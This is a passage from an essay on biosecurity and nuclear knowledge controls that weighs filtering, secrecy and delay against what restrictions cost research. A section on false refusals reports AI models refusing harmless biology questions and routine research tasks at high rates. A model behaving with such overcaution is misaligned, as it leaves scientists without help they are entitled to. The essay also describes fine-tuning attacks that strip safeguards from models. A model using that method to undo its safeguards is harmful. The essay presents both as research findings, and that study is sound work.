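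People can still find public data that has been left out of one model. This is why the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels would restrict new data at its source.

Filtering has lasted longer in language models, at least in one careful experiment. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several small models from scratch, with the same design but different training documents. A program searched the documents for terms linked to dangerous biology. In one version, it removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the total. In a gentler version, a second program checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

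The researchers then tested the models on questions that are harmless but close to knowledge useful for weapons. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of the test, in which a model cannot compare the possible answers. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

More importantly, the filtered models resisted the researchers' attempts to put the knowledge back. Developers usually add safeguards after training a model, and other people can remove them with a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, and did more than ten times better than earlier methods. One of the best existing safeguards quickly failed even when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which had no such effect on the filtered models.

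A filtered model can still use information it is given, and the filtered models did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding a second kind of safeguard helped, but no combination they tried withstood both retraining and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the AI would add little. Zhang and colleagues' virology exercise, in which novices who already had the key paper gained nothing from AI, is weak evidence for the same view. However, a passage in technical language is less useful to a beginner who has nobody to explain it.

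Ten thousand steps is also not very many, since the attack took about 17 hours on two chips and running it longer would have cost little. O'Brien and colleagues think the text would be harder to get than the computing power. The test they used and its documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and they estimate that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help to assemble suitable material. They have not tested this with truly dangerous information, and their models were far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

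The results for genome models and language models may differ because what the developers left out is easier to replace in one case than in the other. An exclusion may last weeks if the missing material is a public collection of virus sequences, but it could last much longer if an expert has to find and select the material.

### What a delay is worth

Prevention means that the people who would misuse knowledge never get it, while delay means they get it later. Delay is most valuable when defences improve in the meantime.

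Suppose a laboratory discovers how a disease could become more dangerous. Vaccine developers would need four years to respond once they had the finding, and another laboratory will publish the same result in year 3 whatever happens. (These figures are invented.)

| What the laboratory does | Attackers can use the finding from | Vaccine ready | Years of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | Year 0 | Year 4 | 4 |
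| Tells nobody | Year 3 | Year 7 | 4 |
| Tells only the vaccine developers, who start work | Year 3 | Year 4 | 1 |
| Tells only the vaccine developers, who do nothing | Year 3 | Never | No end |

Telling nobody postpones the dangerous period without shortening it. The three-year delay still has some value, because a group that wants to attack may break up or lose interest in that time. Telling the vaccine developers cuts the dangerous period from four years to one. If the other laboratory took five years instead of three, the vaccine would be ready first, and the delay would protect people about as well as prevention would.

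The nine-month delay before *Science* published Fouchier's paper achieved little of this. The American government never built its channel for sharing the details with scientists who needed them, and the minority on the board doubted that health officials could use them in time anyway. The delay did let the board study the work more closely and conclude that it was less dangerous than it had first seemed.

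Delaying access to knowledge can also help against nuclear weapons, even though no vaccine protects against them. If Iraq had known from the start which enrichment method would work, it might have built a bomb before war and inspections ended its programme.

### One laboratory, thousands of people or a download

Secrecy is most likely to work when very few people know the secret. In *Intelligence Support to the Life Science Community*, an article in a CIA journal, Petro judged US controls on certain nuclear technologies "relatively successful" because the government imposed them while the field was young and only a handful of people had the expertise. It could offer those people money and secure laboratories in return for working in secret. But another laboratory may reach the same result. If the Dutch government had stopped Fouchier from publishing, the US government would still have had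 to stop Kawaoka.

When Petro wrote in 2004, tens of thousands of researchers around the world worked in biology. Once that many people can work something out, a government that restricts its own scientists mostly affects who publishes first. The restriction may still hinder amateurs, who depend on a clear published account, but a well-staffed programme can do without one. Similarly, several countries built centrifuges with little outside help.

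A model that only one laboratory has can spread widely within hours of being released for download, and every copy works as well as the original. An apprentice, by comparison, takes years to learn part of what a master knows. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of models also fails to restrict it if even one developer of a capable open model leaves it in, because users who want that knowledge can choose that model.

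In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues cited estimates that open models trailed the best closed ones by six to twelve months. Keeping a dangerous ability inside hosted models might therefore delay its arrival in open models by up to a year, if the developers of open models don't filter it out. A government could do a lot in a year, but the United States has not used its time well so far. For example, its rules on screening DNA orders are long overdue.

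### Secrets that stay secret

Outsiders know about all of these cases because something went wrong or somebody objected. Lawsuits, leaks and arguments between scientists leave records. If a researcher quietly decides not to publish and nobody else makes the discovery, historians may find no trace of it. The known cases therefore probably make secrecy look less effective than it is. Even Petro, who judges nuclear controls favourably, offers a view of why they worked but no count of the secrets that governments kept and lost.

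Some failures are hidden too. A government may believe a weapon design is still secret years after a spy has copied it. Nobody knows which of these errors is larger.

Governments could use their own files to learn more about how long technical secrets last. When officials lift an old secrecy order on a patent application, for example, they could check whether and when anyone else had published the same invention. A few hundred such comparisons would give a rough estimate, although they would miss rivals who made the same discovery and kept it secret.

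## What restrictions cost science, students and other countries

A control that keeps dangerous knowledge from an attacker usually also keeps it from many other people, nearly all of whom want it for ordinary reasons. Researchers have measured some of the resulting harm, but mostly for restrictions that had little to do with weapons of mass destruction.

M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues (2010) studied American research on anthrax and Ebola after Congress tightened the security laws. Morse (2015), a scientist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports their figures in a review, *Pathogen Security*. Gross's *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022) examines inventions that the US government ordered secret during the Second World War. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), examines what happened when German and Allied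 scientists stopped working together in 1914. The most recent evidence concerns the China Initiative, a US Justice Department campaign against Chinese economic espionage that began in 2018, and comes from Stanford SCCEI's research brief *Reverse Brain Drain?* and Chemistry World's *US–China tensions appear to be damaging countries’ science, analysis finds*.

| Restriction | Comparison | Measured change | Did it concern weapons of mass destruction? |
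|---|---|---|---|
| US laws of 2001 and 2002 on anthrax, Ebola and other listed agents (Morse) | Papers per $1 million of funding before and after 2002, with an unlisted bacterium as a control | Anthrax fell from 17 to 3, Ebola from 14 to 6, the unlisted bacterium from 26 to 17 | Yes, but the laws mainly control who may hold the organisms |
| Secrecy orders on over 11,000 US patent applications, 1940–45 (Gross) | Patents that were secret for years and patents that were secret briefly, each set against similar open ones | Briefly secret patents were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later | Only as an analogy; the study leaves out the atomic bomb patents |
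| War and a scientific boycott after 1914 (Iaria and colleagues) | US biochemists, who relied on enemy research, and US biologists, who relied on American research | Biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to biologists' | Only as an analogy |
| The China Initiative, 2018–22 (Stanford SCCEI; Chemistry World) | Scientists and students of Chinese origin before and after it began | Departures rose by 75%; graduate students became 16% less likely to attend a US doctoral programme | Only as an analogy |

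### Fewer papers for the money

The laws on anthrax and Ebola require laboratories to register and the government to vet everyone who handles a listed organism. Research funding rose sharply after the attacks of 2001, and so did the number of papers, but each paper cost far more than before.

Research on the unlisted bacterium, *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, also yielded a third fewer papers per dollar, so the new laws cannot explain the whole decline. A rough adjustment for that trend suggests that an anthrax paper became about 3.7 times as expensive and an Ebola paper about 1.5 times. Morse thought even the remaining difference could have other causes, because Dias and colleagues did not adjust for the kind of research or the rising cost of animal experiments in secure laboratories. Researchers may also spend money less efficiently when their field suddenly receives a lot of it.

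Interviews give a better idea of what the rules themselves did. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at a US Army laboratory, described the delays to Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. In 1998 she got clearance for the most secure laboratory in about a month. By 2010 newcomers were waiting six to nine months before they could begin training in a less secure one. Her group had also spent nine months trying to get a sample from Germany of the virus that killed an American soldier in Afghanistan. Extra Army rules caused some of these delays.

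Students also risked prosecution. A graduate student at the University of Connecticut who was told to clear out a freezer kept some tissue from an animal infected with anthrax. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* reports that prosecutors charged the student with "unjustified possession of a select agent", although the student's supervisors said keeping specimens was normal practice.

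In one survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of the scientists affected nevertheless agreed that the government should regulate these organisms. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, and only one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments. Nobody kept comparable records before the laws, so these figures can't show how many thefts the laws prevented.

These results are a problem for people who want to control materials and leave knowledge free, because controls on materials can also slow research, even if anyone may read and publish the findings.

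### Inventions nobody could build on

Gross's study is the best evidence on secrecy itself. During World War II, the US patent office ordered about one in 25 patent applications kept secret, including some on radar, codes and synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all the orders at the end of November 1945, so an application from 1940 might have been secret for five years, and one from early 1945 for only a few months.

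Gross compared secret patents with open ones from the same year and field, because officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy and a simple comparison would be misleading. The patents kept secret longer did worse, mainly because fewer inventors built on them in the first few years. The gap later faded, which suggests that secrecy delayed work rather than permanently preventing it.

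Firms that had received many secrecy orders in a field were more likely to stop patenting in it, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and firms without government research contracts were affected most. Secrecy also kept products off the market. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in Du Pont's catalogues for 1944 and 1946, compared with about 10% of similar terms from open patents.

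Firms with wartime research contracts were an exception. They could ask permission to share a secret invention with other trusted firms, and Gross found no measurable loss of later citations to their patents. The harm from secrecy may therefore depend largely on whether the people who could use a finding are allowed to see it, which supports the idea of sharing dangerous results with vaccine developers.

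The orders also seem to have worked. Technical words from secret patents became more common in books and other patents only after 1945, which shows that the inventions stayed out of print but doesn't rule out that spies obtained them.

Such orders are now much rarer. Between 2005 and 2015 the patent office issued 1,171 among 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000.

### Scientists cut off from each other

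In 1914 Allied and German scientists lost access to each other's journals and conferences, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted the Germans. Iaria and colleagues found that the share of citations going to recent enemy research fell by about 85% compared with research from home. Citations to older enemy research did not fall in the same way, so scientists probably cited less of the new work because they didn't know about it, not because they disliked its authors.

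Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of foreign papers lost at least twice as much productivity as those who had relied on the top 3%. A control that blocks only a few papers could therefore do substantial harm to research if those papers are the ones everyone else needs. But the war cut off almost all exchange between the two sides, and no proposal for controlling weapons knowledge goes nearly that far, so the 30% fall in biochemists' output is a poor estimate of how much such a proposal would reduce scientists' output.

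The Justice Department's China Initiative was closer to modern screening, though it mostly concerned trade secrets and undisclosed foreign ties. The department brought more than 20 cases against scientists of Chinese descent. According to Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome*, most ended in acquittals or hung juries, and the department closed the initiative in early 2022.

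It affected many more people than those charged. In a survey reported by Stanford SCCEI, 61% of scientists of Chinese descent had considered leaving the United States and 45% avoided applying for federal grants. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer the survey. Departures were already rising before 2018, and the pandemic and Chinese recruitment could also have contributed to the later increase.

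Two-thirds of the scientists who left moved to China. If Carrigan is right that weapons programmes depend on citizens who trained abroad and came home, a policy that frightens trained scientists into going home may spread more expertise than it protects. The people deterred from coming at all are a separate loss, which the Dutch research groups that stopped hiring Iranians never measured.

### False refusals by AI systems

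Several teams published figures in 2026 on how often AI models refuse biology questions, and their results differ widely.

In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) put 542 questions to 52 AI models. They judged 144 of the questions safe for anyone to ask, and most models answered more than 98% of these. The two strictest, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, refused 24% and 21% of them. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* explains that cautious models mostly refused questions close to dangerous subjects, not plainly harmless biology. Virologists routinely work close to dangerous subjects, so such refusals could still hinder their work.

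Refusals are more common when AI agents attempt whole research tasks. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) took its routine tasks from published research, so a refusal blocks help with a method that a journal was willing to publish. When asked to do the work directly, models refused legitimate research more often than disguised threats. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that they refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the tasks that testers had designed to conceal a threat.

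*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) found refusal rates from under 1% to about 95% across 19 models, but its requests included some involving dangerous organisms and toxins as well as harmless ones. Refusal rates also depend heavily on the test. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 had the highest rate in that study, yet it refused fewer than 30% of the risky questions in *BioTIER*.

A single refusal can stop an automated project. If an agent has to complete ten steps and has a 5% chance of refusing each one, it will stop before the end about 40% of the time. (The figures are invented and treat the steps as independent.)

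When a chat model refuses a question, the user can often ask another model. In a test described in bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about a method for diagnosing infections, but the five other models tested answered it. An expert rated two of the open-weight ones above Anthropic's earlier Opus 5. This was only one question, but it shows why refusals may hinder researchers little and may also achieve little as a safeguard. In *BioTIER*, the most permissive model answered 95% of the questions that the testers wanted models to refuse.

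Safeguards can improve without causing more false refusals. Between May and July 2026, the share of risky *BioTIER* questions that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from about 46% to about 74%, while its answers to safe questions hardly changed. *BioFirewall* (2026), a specialised tool for screening genetic designs, refused none of 288 legitimate plans. But its developers generated those plans from templates, and real scientists might phrase their requests in ways that lead to more false refusals.

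Verified access ought to help, but there seem to be no published figures on how many false refusals it prevents. Marshall and colleagues propose letting verified scientists ask about a middle category of sensitive research, while the most dangerous questions would stay blocked. Everyone should already get answers to safe questions, so reducing false refusals of those questions requires more accurate filters, not identity checks.

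Restrictions may also burden some countries more than others. The United States lists Lassa virus as a potential weapon, but in Nigeria it is a common cause of illness. A Nigerian vaccine researcher therefore has more reason to ask about it than most American scientists.

### The promise of peaceful exchange

Developing countries object on legal as well as practical grounds, because the treaties that forbid helping with weapons also commit their parties to help with peaceful science. Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information". Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention contains almost the same commitment for biology, and adds that parties should avoid hampering each other's economic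 or technological development.

These promises explicitly include information, unlike the duties not to assist with weapons. A country that is refused a reactor course or a virus sample can therefore cite treaty language that seems to entitle it to one.

About 190 states belong to each treaty, but much smaller groups draw up the lists of controlled goods and know-how. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 member governments, and the Australia Group has 42 plus the European Union. Both meet in private, and most of the countries affected have no vote. Critics see the groups as a cartel of rich countries protecting their lead. They also point to 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main restriction. India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas the countries that had given up nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear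 technology got no such favour.

The suppliers reply that the right in Article IV covers only peaceful uses and must conform with the treaty's ban on acquiring weapons. A government that exports without checking the buyer could break its promise not to assist a weapons programme. Governments formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group because India had used a research reactor supplied by Canada to make plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. Suppliers also argue that a licence requirement is not a ban, that they refuse few applications, and that they would trade less if they could not check where the goods were going.

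Both sides can find support in the texts. Suppliers are justified in refusing help to a buyer they have good reason to suspect, but their procedure is hard to defend because a refused buyer usually cannot see the evidence and has no neutral body to appeal to. A low refusal rate also leaves out orders that sellers turn away to avoid the paperwork. But an appeal court made up of every party to the treaty would include some of the suspected governments, and suppliers would be reluctant to show it their intelligence.

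The dispute has complicated efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. In 2022 the parties set up a working group to try again. Its tasks include designing one body to promote cooperation under Article X and another to review new science. Many developing countries care most about the cooperation body, and the group works by consensus, so any party can block agreement. The group hoped to finish by the end of 2025, but its final deadline is the next review conference, due by 2027. In 2026, Khotcholava was still writing about what a strengthened convention would need to cover.

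### Defences built on open data

Restrictions meant to prevent attacks can also weaken defences against them. In January 2020 Chinese scientists posted the genome of the new coronavirus online. Vaccine developers started work from the sequence within days, without waiting for a sample of the virus, and the first volunteer received an experimental vaccine in March. Laboratories around the world also used the sequence to build diagnostic tests, and later shared millions more genomes to track new variants.

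These defences would also work against a deliberate outbreak. Edward You, a former FBI agent who worked on the first US guidance for screening DNA orders, argues in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that AI's uses in defence deserve at least as much attention as its dangers.

Data can be shared widely without anonymous access, though. Many of the coronavirus genomes went into GISAID, a database whose users must register and accept conditions, and scientists around the world still used it. Light controls like these probably do little harm to research. The case for openness is much stronger for data on a virus that is already spreading than for an experiment that makes a virus more dangerous.

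### How much safety would pay for the loss?

Suppose that research on a group of diseases saves 2,000 lives a year, and that a new rule would slow it enough to lose 5% of that benefit, or 100 lives. Suppose also that the yearly chance of an attack with one of these diseases is 0.1%, and that an attack would kill a million people. Expected deaths from attacks are then 1,000 a year, and the rule has to remove 10% of that risk to break even:

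share of risk to remove = lives lost to slower research ÷ expected deaths from attacks

The table changes one assumption at a time. All the figures are invented.

| Case | Lives lost to slower research each year | Expected deaths from attacks each year | Share of risk the rule must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| A broad rule that costs 20% of the research benefit | 400 | 1,000 | 40% |
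| A narrow rule that costs 0.5% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| An attack is ten times less likely | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| An attack would kill ten million people | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |

The same rule could be well worth having or a serious mistake, depending on how likely an attack is. Righetti's range is 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year. To prevent as many deaths as it causes, a rule that leads to 100 deaths a year would have to remove about 8% of the risk at the low end of that range, but only 0.03% at the high end.

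The formula also leaves out the possibility that slower research could make an attack deadlier. If the rule delayed vaccines enough to raise an attack's death toll by 10%, it would have to cut the chance of an attack by about 18% instead of 10%.

Nobody has a good estimate of how much valuable research was lost. Papers per dollar are easy to count, but a missing paper might have been trivial or led to a vaccine. Scientists can describe the projects they abandoned, but not what they would have discovered. Pandora Report's *Opportunity Cost Case Studies* (2018) describes a framework for tracing a pathogen rule from its direct costs to its eventual effects on biodefence, and recommends using it before the rule takes effect. The official forecast for the 2002 law covered only direct costs. It estimated that compliance would cost each institution between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year,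 according to Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents*.

The reduction in risk is even harder to measure, because attacks are so rare. If the chance of an attack were 0.1% a year and a rule halved it, a country could go centuries without an attack with or without the rule. Governments could still learn more about how much a rule hinders research by introducing it in some laboratories a year before others and comparing their research.
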